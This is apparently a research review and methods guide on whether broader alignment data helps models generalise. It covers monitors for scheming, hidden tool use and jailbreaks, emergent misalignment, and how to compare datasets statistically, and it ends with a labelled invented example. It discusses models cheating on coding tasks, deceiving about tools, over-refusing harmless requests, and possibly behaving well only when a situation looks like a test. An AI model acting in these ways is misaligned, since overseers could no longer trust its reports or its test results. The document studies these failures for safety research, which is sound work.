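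A further experiment compared two ways of improving a short list of rules, which is nearly a direct test of explanation against coverage. One version of the document explained the values behind five rules, and another of equal length expanded the rules into many more specific ones. The training data for each version had the same number of tokens. Both versions led to less misalignment than the bare rules, but explanations were better at stopping models from twisting the rules to justify harm. For one model, the rate of this reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. For the other, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with extra rules. Covering more cases therefore helped, but on this measure a developer with limited space would have done at least as well by explaining the cases already covered.

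### Combining failure types in one classifier

A commercial model may have seen almost every known kind of failure in training, which makes it hard to tell whether it can handle a new one. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own safety classifiers on restricted data. Their benchmark, MOOD, has a basic training set of about 85,000 conversations and seven test sets, each with a different kind of failure that they kept out of the training set. A classifier's score on a test set is its recall, the share of bad conversations it flags. The researchers set its threshold so that it flags 1% of safe conversations like those in the training set.

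One experiment tested whether diversity helps by adding some of the failure types to the training data. Comparing results before and after would be misleading, because some types resemble each other. For example, the benchmark has two types of deception about tools, in which the assistant either makes false claims about what a tool did or hides that it used one. A classifier trained on the first might catch the second because the conversations look alike, even if more diverse training data had no general benefit.

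The researchers therefore compared two ways of using the same extra data. Suppose they hold out scheming as the failure type to test. In the first method, they train six classifiers, each on the basic set plus one of the other six types, and count a scheming conversation as caught if any of the six flags it. In the second, they train a single classifier on the basic set plus all six types. If scheming resembles jailbreaks, which are attacks that get around a model's safety training, both methods can benefit. But if the single classifier catches conversations that none of the six could catch, the likely cause is the combination of types, because resemblance to one type can't easily explain the result.

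The middle columns of this table give the recall of classifiers built on Gemma 2 9B. The last column covers six models from the Gemma and Qwen families.

| Failure type held out | Any of six narrower classifiers | One classifier with all six other types | Models in which the single classifier did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 58.4% | 81.6% | 6 of 6 |
| Hidden tool use | 23.5% | 40.7% | 4 of 6 |
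| False claims about tools | 28.4% | 30.7% | 2 of 6 |
| Insecure code | 0.4% | 1.9% | 4 of 6 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 58.8% | 58.2% | 2 of 6 |
| Attempts to control the user | 90.7% | 88.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Jailbreaks | 68.6% | 61.2% | 1 of 6 |

Diversity clearly helped with scheming, with gains of 5 to 34 points across the six models. It helped with hidden tool use in all three Gemma models, but two of the three Qwen models did worse, and the third caught only 1.5% of cases. It did not consistently help with the other failure types. Over all 42 comparisons, the single classifier did better in 19, worse in 22 and equally well in one. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on diverse data alone to prevent unfamiliar failures.

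The comparison somewhat favors the six narrower classifiers. Each may flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single classifier is limited to 1%. Its small losses, such as the 2.2 points for attempts to control the user, are therefore poor evidence that diversity does harm. However, the single classifier had more training data. When scheming was held out, it trained on about 9,200 conversations in addition to the basic 85,000, while each narrower classifier had between about 600 and 2,200 extra. These additions are small relative to the basic set, but the experiment does not hold size fixed.

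It also tests whether a classifier can recognise a failure, which may be easier or harder than training a language model to avoid one. Its results still match, in one respect, those of the matched experiment by Zheng and colleagues, whose classifier learned most of what it needed for six unseen sources of risk from only two. In both studies, how much another type helped depended on what it had in common with the held-out type. Insecure code had so little in common with the other types that the best classifier trained on all of them caught only about 10% of it.

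### How far narrow data can carry

Training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on many others. Researchers first noticed this when models trained to write insecure code or give dangerous medical advice began to misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behaviour spreads in the same way.

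One experiment replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with health conversations, rewarding behaviour such as admitting uncertainty and correcting mistakes. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Fourteen of these gains and one of the two losses were statistically significant. On a test of cheating in impossible coding tasks, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where a higher score means less cheating.

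Health conversations are narrow only in subject. They can call for honesty, caution and respect for a person's choices, which also matter in coding and business. In the linear model of preference learning, this corresponds to different scenarios sharing a feature. The result is therefore a weaker argument against paying for coverage than a developer might think.

Another OpenAI experiment tested whether varied conversations help regardless of what the model is rewarded for in them. The researchers had a wider dataset covering fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in twelve domains, including law and education. Training on it improved results on 44 of 53 evaluations. They then trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions. This model did not improve significantly over the usual training on any of ten representative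 evaluations, whereas rewarding the beneficial traits had significantly improved results on seven of them. The range of scenarios was identical, so breadth alone produced no measurable gain here. This matches Anthropic's finding that varied prompts helped little without good responses.

The health-only data raised scores by 11.3 points on average and the wider data by 9.1 points, but the two averages cover different sets of evaluations, so we can't tell from them whether the wider data generalised better.

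Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The model trained on the wider data refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But the refusals do not account for most of the gains. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at prompts that neither model refused, the model trained on the wider data still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

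There is also evidence from inside models that different harms have something in common. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that a model needs to produce harmful responses. For each weight $W$ they calculated

$$W\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W},$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on a set of harmful responses. Setting the weight to zero would change the loss by roughly the negative of this number, so a strongly negative value identifies a weight that helps the model to produce those responses. The researchers set such weights to zero unless they were also important for ordinary tasks. They removed no more than about one weight in 100,000, and the models became much less able to give harmful responses, even under attacks that bypass refusal.

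When the researchers used only responses about malware to choose the weights, the models also produced much less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm. The same was true for almost every other pair of harm types, even though the researchers had excluded prompts that belonged to both types. This makes it more plausible that safety data on one type of harm can affect another.

A dataset may still need more than one type of harmful request. The experiment shows that the shared weights are necessary for harmful responses, but the full mechanism also includes other parts of the model. The experiment also removed weights, which is different from training. Orgad and colleagues found that refusing a request and producing a harmful response depend on largely separate weights, so a model might still have to learn refusal one type of harm at a time. Removing the weights for harmful responses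 also didn't prevent emergent misalignment, which depended on a different set of weights. A developer might therefore be able to use fewer types of harmful request but still need separate data for agents that misbehave without any harmful request.

An older experiment found a similar limit. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaVA, an early model that accepts images, on 500 safety images and some ordinary data. When they removed every privacy example from the pool, the model still learned to refuse all the harmful privacy images in the test. But training on text-only safety data reduced the success rate of attacks that hide a harmful request inside a picture only from 90.4% to 87.0%, while training on safety images reduced it to zero. The model handled a new type of harm in a familiar format much better than familiar types of harm in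 a new format. Models have changed a great deal since then, but Anthropic had a similar problem when its chat data failed to protect agents.

How a developer trains on thin data can matter as much as how thin the data is. Kumar and colleagues made their models safer partly by presenting preference pairs from easiest to hardest. To score each pair's difficulty, they had the untrained model answer the prompt and used embeddings to check whether its answer was closer to the safe response or the unsafe one. They treated a pair as hard if the answer was close to the unsafe response.

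Kumar and colleagues describe the improvement as largest for the thinly covered categories, and in percentage points it was. Harmful responses fell by 22.2 points there and by 12.1 points in the other categories. The proportional reductions were almost the same, at 75% and 73%. So the new order made the model safer in general rather than for rare harms in particular, and the thinly covered categories fell by more points because they started with a higher rate of harmful responses. Still, the gap between the two groups shrank from 13 points to 3 without any new data. The thin categories made up 14% of the training prompts, or roughly 1,000 pairs, so this result applies to categories with few examples and doesn't show what happens when there are none.

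### The argument over broadening the training set

People who want broader alignment data argue that neural networks usually do better on cases between their training examples than on cases outside their range. A network that has seen forks with three and five tines will probably recognise one with four, but it may fail on one with two. A model that has learned to be harmless in short chats may also fail when it first has to manage a company's accounts or decide whether to accept a shutdown.

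One proposal is to broaden the data in two ways. Developers could add examples of the decisions that matter most, such as whether to evade human control or what to do with an opportunity to gain power. They could also vary details that should not affect the decision, such as the length of the conversation, the setting and the wording. Robotics researchers similarly randomise the colours and lighting in a simulation so that a robot learns to ignore them. The new examples could form a small part of the training data, so the drawbacks of adding them might be small compared with the risk of leaving these decisions to chance.

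It is hard to know what to vary, because nobody has a good list of the dimensions along which a language model's situations differ. The model represents text with thousands of numbers, so a few thousand new examples can cover only a tiny part of the space of possible representations. Training on diverse scenarios therefore depends on the model having already learned broad concepts, such as honesty, that the new examples can build on. The model may also have learned narrower concepts, such as honesty when somebody is likely to check, and the examples may reinforce those instead.

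The most serious objection is that data close to the safety tests may teach a model to recognise tests. Scenarios about blackmail and escape tend to be dramatic and full of convenient details. A model could learn to behave well whenever a situation looks staged, which would improve its test scores without making it safer in real use. Critics of the proposal say something like this happened to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they think became better at spotting evaluations because it was trained on test-like scenarios.

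Anthropic's experiments fit this account. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on data resembling the tests lowered the misalignment rate on those tests but did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. They regard such training as risky because it can hide a problem that remains. But a model that had only learned a narrow lesson about blackmail would show the same pattern, so the results don't establish that the model was recognising tests.

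Supporters of broader data reply that the real problem is narrowness, and that if the added examples all look like tests, they should be varied until no common style separates them from ordinary use. The advice data offers some support, since it looks like normal conversation and still improved behaviour on the tests. But the critics' worry remains for the most important decisions, because a convincing situation in which an AI could seize control of a company is hard to write, unlike a realistic conversation about copyright.

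The OpenAI study provides a partial check, because 16 of its 53 evaluations used data from real use of the company's products. The model trained on the wider set of beneficial behaviour did better on 14 of the 16, by an average of 3.6 points, so its improvement was evidently not limited to artificial prompts. But the average gain over all 53 evaluations was 9.1 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. Part of this difference might be because the model recognised some evaluations as tests. The real-use evaluations may also have measured different behaviour or left less room for improvement.

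### What would settle the dispute

The missing experiment would vary breadth and response quality separately. Researchers could use Anthropic's advice data to make four datasets of equal size, pairing few or many kinds of dilemma with rewritten or ordinary responses. They would then test the trained models for failures in situations unlike any of the dilemmas. If the narrow set with rewritten responses did as well as the broad one, that would mean the variety of scenarios contributed little to the original result. If breadth helped only when the responses were good, that would explain why studies that vary only the prompts often find little effect.

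Experiments also need to vary the number of scenario types over a wider range. Researchers could keep the total number of entries fixed, train on one type, then two, four, eight and so on, and measure behaviour on types held out from the beginning. If most failures share a mechanism, the benefit should level off after a few types. Otherwise, covering each new family of failures should bring a further improvement, mainly on similar families. Results so far suggest the answer differs between new subjects and new formats, so the held-out types should include both.

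Such an experiment would need models that have not already learned about the held-out failures, and the restricted training sets of Feng and colleagues are a useful precedent for this. It would also have to rule out test recognition as the explanation for the broad dataset's advantage. Researchers could check whether the advantage is as large on real user conversations as on written scenarios, and whether it remains when they rewrite the scenarios to look less like tests. If the advantage disappeared in either case, the broad data would have taught the models mainly how to pass tests.

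## How to test which of two equal-sized datasets is better

A small team can compare two datasets of equal size by training the same model on each of them many times and testing the results on prompts that neither dataset contains. Most of the work is keeping everything else the same. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends changing only one variable at a time, and its own results show how hard this is. The researchers fine-tuned small models on two public sets of ordinary instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, with 14,624 entries each. Dolly contained more tokens, so training on it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service cost $37.95, compared with $17.42 for Alpaca.

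The random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training examples, also affected the results. After the same training on Dolly, a one-billion-parameter Llama model complied with either 73% or 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. A team that trained only once on each dataset could easily mistake a gap like this for a difference between the datasets.

### Decide what would count as better

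Before training, the team should write down what the model is for, which scenarios matter and how much weight each one gets, because changing the weights can change which dataset ranks higher. It should also choose one main outcome and the smallest difference that would affect its choice of dataset. Making these choices in advance prevents the team from later picking whichever result favours one dataset. With twenty independent outcomes and no real difference, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level.

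Predicting the size of the difference in advance makes a weak result easier to recognise. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek. They predicted that 15,607 examples selected for the structure of their reasoning would beat 15,607 random ones by more than two points. The model trained on the selected examples scored 69.5, and the one trained on random examples scored 69.0. Without the prediction, that half-point lead might have been mistaken for modest support.

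### Match and audit the data

If one dataset is larger, the team can remove entries from it at random until the two are the same size. It should then report the number of tokens, unique prompts and training steps for both. The two datasets will take the same number of steps if the batch size and number of passes are the same, unless the training software packs several short entries into one sequence, which makes the number of steps depend on tokens.

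Two datasets usually can't be matched on everything. If one has longer responses, equal token counts mean unequal numbers of entries. A practical solution is to run the main comparison with equal entries and a smaller one with equal tokens. If the same dataset does better in both, response length is unlikely to be the reason. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) matched tokens in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*. They sorted examples by a quality score, divided them into low, middle and high groups with roughly equal numbers of tokens, and trained on each group separately. The number of unique prompts partly reflects coverage, so a team should report it without forcing it to be equal.

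Training settings can also decide which dataset wins. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, compared two well-known sets of 1,000 demonstrations, LIMA and Alpaca-Longest, using Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. They tried 16 combinations of learning rate, batch size, number of passes and learning-rate schedule. Alpaca-Longest won clearly under some and LIMA under others. Most earlier studies had used three passes over datasets of this size, but fifteen worked much better. Moon and colleagues recommend comparing datasets at the best settings found for each. To keep this fair, a team can try the same short list of settings on both datasets and choose the best settings for each using prompts that don't appear in the final test.

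The next step is to audit the labels and responses. Reviewers who don't know which dataset a pair came from should relabel a random sample. With 300 pairs from each dataset and an error rate near 10%, the estimated error rate is accurate to within about 3.4 percentage points. The reviewers should also judge whether each preferred response is good, not just better than the alternative. If the broader dataset performs better but also has cleaner labels, the result is weak evidence that breadth made the difference.

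The team also needs one list-based and one embedding-based measure, such as the effective number of scenarios and the Vendi score, because the two have different weaknesses. It should fix the list, the embedding model and the sample size before calculating anything, so nobody can pick the combination that favours one dataset. If the two measures disagree, neither dataset is clearly broader.

### Work out how many prompts to use

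Suppose that the true attack success rates are 27.4% and 23.4%, the figures that Pham and colleagues reported for random and evenly spread safety examples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of test prompts needed to tell two models apart. For models that each answer their own set of independent prompts once, it becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

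The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). With these values, $n$ is about 1,850 prompts per model.

The test needs fewer prompts if both models get the same ones. A prompt that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels when the team subtracts one score from the other. If the models' scores correlate at 0.5, about 930 prompts are enough.

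The prompts have to be independent, and many safety tests contain fewer independent prompts than rows. According to *Intent Laundering* (2026), more than 45% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a common test of harmful requests, are near-identical to others in the set. If prompts come in groups of five variations and scores within a group correlate at 0.5, each prompt provides a third as much information, and the team needs about 5,550 prompts instead of 1,850. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions could make the standard error more than three times as large. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that handles both paired and grouped prompts, so a small team doesn't have to write this analysis itself.

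### Count training runs, not prompts

Testing with more prompts can only show which of two trained models is safer. A claim that one dataset is better concerns all the models that training on it might produce, and each training run yields just one of them. The training run is therefore the unit of replication, and a thousand prompts answered by one model are repeated measurements of a single case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) follows this rule, noting that its 200 test questions are no substitute for 200 training seeds. For the same reason, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, as repeated measurements of one run.

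Suppose the attack success rate varies between runs on the same data with a standard deviation of 3 points. Two runs on the same dataset would then differ by 4 points or more about 35% of the time. If a team trained once on each of two datasets and found a gap of 4 points, it couldn't tell whether the data or the random seed had caused the gap, even if it tested each model on a million prompts.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the standard formula for the number of runs per dataset. With standard deviation $\sigma$, true difference $\Delta$ and 80% power, it is

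$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

For $\sigma = 3$ and $\Delta = 4$, this gives about nine runs per dataset. A t-test needs about ten, because it accounts for the error in estimating the standard deviation from the same few runs. Detecting a 2-point difference would take four times as many runs.

The calculation for prompts leaves out the error from runs, and the calculation for runs leaves out the error from prompts. With exactly nine runs per dataset and 1,850 prompts, power could therefore fall to about 50% if the two datasets' models answered different sets of prompts. Giving every model the same prompts removes much of the extra error.

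The standard deviation is hard to estimate. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration with three seeds, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. These scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and at that level detecting a 4-point difference would take about 19 runs per dataset. But the 95% interval for that standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so three runs are too few to plan from. A pilot of five or more runs on one dataset is better, and those runs can count towards the final comparison if nothing else changes.

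Ideally, each run has its own seed and its own random subsample of the dataset. Varying the subsample shows whether a result depends on a few unusually helpful entries. Ten subsamples with one seed each are better than five with two seeds each, because runs on the same subsample are not fully independent. But two random draws of 5,000 entries from a dataset of 6,000 share about 4,170 of them, so they differ less than two newly collected datasets would. A team can measure the variation from training alone by keeping the entries fixed and changing only the seed. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) did this with three seeds per dataset and varied the random selection of data separately.

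All the runs should start from the same base model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* and found that pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. Using different base models for the two datasets could therefore hide a real effect of the alignment data or create a false one.

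### Test covered, held-out and harmless requests

The test needs new prompts from scenarios that both datasets cover, prompts from scenarios that neither covers, and harmless requests that look dangerous. To create the second group, the team picks several scenario types before training, deletes every example of them from both datasets, and makes the sizes equal again. A type that is missing from only one dataset doesn't belong in this group, because the model trained on the other dataset will have learned from examples of it. The base model's earlier training may also have included the held-out types, a problem that Feng and colleagues avoided by restricting what their classifiers learned. Testing the base model before any new training at least gives a baseline.

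The harmless requests test for over-refusal. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes the safety training of a small Brazilian model. One version handled all 16 harmful test prompts safely but refused half of the 34 harmless ones.

Their work also shows why a team should test the answers a model writes rather than rely on its training statistics. In one DPO run, the model learned to rank almost every training pair correctly, yet it refused none of the 16 harmful prompts in the test.

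The team should report the failure rate in the worst category as well as the average, which can hide a dangerous category. Measuring the worst category reliably takes more prompts than many tests provide. The version of SORRY-Bench that Fraser and colleagues used has 440 prompts, ten in each of 44 categories. If a model's true failure rate were 25% in every category, there would still be a 58% chance that at least one category would show a rate of 60% or more. A team can avoid this exaggeration by using half of the prompts to find the worst category and the other half to measure its failure rate. It should also use at least 100 prompts for any category that matters a lot.

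It also helps to compare results on individual prompts, because models with equal totals can fail on different ones. Menezes and colleagues' final model and a rival each refused 17 of 184 harmless requests, but they refused none of the same ones. A model may also answer the same prompt differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that for an older Llama model, the verdict on a single answer matched the majority verdict on 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts, and that using three answers raised the figure to 95%. One answer per prompt in each run is probably enough for an average over ten training runs, but several are more useful for finding out whether a particular prompt is dangerous.

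### Check for leaks and biased judges

A dataset can produce higher test scores because it contains the test questions. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that 196 of 1,000 test prompts from BeaverTails overlapped with the study's safety training data, 185 of them exactly. Lambert lists other known overlaps, including one between safety tests and WildChat, a collection of real conversations. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six mathematics and science tests scored 10.8 points higher on those tests than one trained on 15,000 clean examples.

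Searching for exact copies misses paraphrases, as *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out. The team should also look for shared phrases and close embeddings, and read the doubtful cases. If a test prompt resembles an entry in either dataset, the team should remove that prompt for both groups of models, so that they all take the same test.

The judge can also favour one dataset. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 write responses to the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a student model on each set of responses. They then used the same three models as judges, and measured how far the win rate a judge gave its own student exceeded the average that student got from two judges. For GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral-7B as the student, the excess averaged 23.6%. It fell to 5.2% when the judges had only labelled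 preference pairs for DPO. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was close to zero.

These tests measured general answer quality, and a judge that only decides whether a response is unsafe may be less biased. It's still sensible to choose a judge from a developer whose models neither wrote nor labelled either dataset, and to compare its verdicts with human ones. In Li and colleagues' experiments, using a judge from the same series as the model that wrote the data, such as GPT-4 Turbo for data from GPT-4o, left a bias of 8.9%. Correcting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced another measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

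A judge may also refuse to score some answers. Menezes and colleagues found that their judge would not score answers to two of the six safety questions in one test, whichever model had written them. In eight earlier reports, they had left those questions out of the average without mentioning it. Teams should count such refusals and have people score the unscored answers.

A test built on one dataset's taxonomy gives that dataset an advantage, because its examples were chosen to cover those categories. The team can use a test whose categories come from neither dataset, or compare the datasets on each one's own test and see whether the winner changes.

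Training small models repeatedly takes little compute, but their results may not carry over to larger ones. For example, choosing pairs of dissimilar responses mainly helped the smallest model Shen and colleagues tested, and Li and colleagues found the most judge bias with the smallest student models. A team that uses a small model for its main comparison should repeat the comparison with a few runs on the largest model its budget allows, and on a second model family if possible.

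### Separate coverage from response quality

Comparing two finished datasets can show which is better for a stated use, and that may be enough for someone choosing between them. But finished datasets usually differ in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show whether coverage, response quality or something else made the difference. A developer needs to know that when deciding what to collect next.

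To find out, the team can use the four-dataset design proposed earlier for Anthropic's advice data, which crosses coverage with response quality. Let $Y_{\text{broad,good}}$ be the average attack success rate after training on the broad set with good responses, and name the others in the same way. The main effect of coverage is

$$\tfrac12\big[(Y_{\text{broad,good}} - Y_{\text{narrow,good}}) + (Y_{\text{broad,poor}} - Y_{\text{narrow,poor}})\big].$$

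The main effect of quality is the average difference between good and poor responses, calculated in the same way. The interaction is

$$(Y_{\text{broad,good}} - Y_{\text{narrow,good}}) - (Y_{\text{broad,poor}} - Y_{\text{narrow,poor}}).$$

The interaction is negative if breadth lowers the attack success rate more when the responses are good. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) applies these formulas to software repair, testing two debugging methods with each of two language models. One method led by 22.2 points with the first model and 18.5 with the second, so its main effect was about 20.4 points and the interaction was only −3.7 points.

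The design is efficient because every run helps estimate both main effects. With 20 runs in total, five on each of the four datasets estimate the effect of coverage as precisely as ten on each of two. Interactions take more runs to detect. With a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, detecting an interaction of 4 points takes about 18 runs per dataset, or 72 in total.

The four datasets must differ only in the intended ways. The good and poor versions should use the same prompts and differ only in their responses. Fraser and colleagues did something similar when they kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with the model's own. Fine-tuning then did much less damage to safety, which showed that the original answers had caused most of the harm, rather than fine-tuning itself. For the narrow datasets, the team should pick different scenario types at random for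 each run. Otherwise the result may depend on whether the chosen types happen to be useful.

Before training, the team should check that its coverage score doesn't change with response quality. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, found a similar problem with a diversity measure used in research on groups of models that vote on answers. The measure correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the models' average error rate, so it provided almost no separate information.

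The team might also run a dose-response test, keeping the dataset size fixed while increasing the number of scenario types from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. A gradual improvement would support coverage as the cause, while a sudden jump at one level would suggest that a particular type had made the difference. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found a gradual improvement for another property of preference data. Performance rose with the gap in quality between the two responses, up to a point, and then levelled off.

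Testing the whole trend is better than testing each step. Menezes and colleagues raised the share of general data in their training mix from 10% to 60% in six steps. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9% at the fifth step, then rose to 11.8% at the sixth. In that last step, refusals rose from two to four among 34 prompts, with one training run at each step, so, as they say, the rise could be noise. With four runs at each of the five coverage levels above, and the same standard deviation of 3 points, a trend test would have 80% power to detect a steady change of about 1.3 points each time the number of types doubles.

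### An example report with invented data

In this invented example, a bank's development team is choosing between two preference datasets, Marlow and Tern, to train a customer assistant. The team's main outcome is the attack success rate, averaged with equal weight over 24 scenario types that appear in both datasets. The team decided in advance that a difference of 4 points would matter. It removed four other scenario types from both datasets to use as held-out scenarios, then cut the datasets to equal size.

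| The data | Marlow | Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Unique prompts | 2,900 | 5,700 |
| Tokens | 3.4 million | 2.9 million |
| Wrong labels among 300 checked pairs | 7% | 12% |
| Preferred response good in itself | 91% | 84% |
| Effective number of scenarios, out of 24 | 6.8 | 17.2 |
| Vendi score of 1,000 random prompts | 38 | 61 |

The team trained the same eight-billion-parameter model ten times on each dataset. Each run used a new seed and 5,000 randomly chosen pairs, and lasted 250 steps. The team removed 63 test prompts that resembled an entry in either dataset, which left 2,400 prompts for the covered types, 800 for the held-out types and 600 harmless look-alikes. The judge came from a developer that had no part in making the data, and it agreed with human reviewers on 94% of 200 answers.

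| Result | Marlow | Tern | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, covered types (main outcome) | 21.8% | 17.1% | −4.7 (−7.5 to −1.9) |
| Attack success, worst covered type | 47.2% (account takeover) | 29.4% (forged documents) | −17.8 (−23.4 to −12.2) |
| Attack success, held-out types | 31.0% | 28.6% | −2.4 (−5.2 to 0.4) |
| Refusals of harmless look-alikes | 6.1% | 9.8% | 3.7 (1.8 to 5.6) |

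The intervals reflect variation between training runs and treat the test prompts as fixed. In a smaller comparison with equal token counts, the datasets ranked in the same order on the main outcome. Tern is better for the covered scenarios despite having more wrong labels, but training on it makes the model refuse more harmless requests. The result for held-out scenarios is inconclusive.

To find out whether coverage would help there, the team built four new datasets and trained on each five times. The standard deviation between runs was 3 points. These were the attack success rates on the held-out types:

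| | Few scenario types | Many scenario types |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary responses | 36% | 33% |
| Improved responses | 27% | 22% |

Broader coverage lowered the rate by 4 points on average (95% interval 1.2 to 6.8), and better responses lowered it by 10 (7.2 to 12.8). The interaction was −2 points (−7.7 to 3.7), so the team can't tell whether breadth helps more when the responses are good. The team chooses Tern and plans to correct the labels, improve the responses and add harmless requests before paying for new scenario types.
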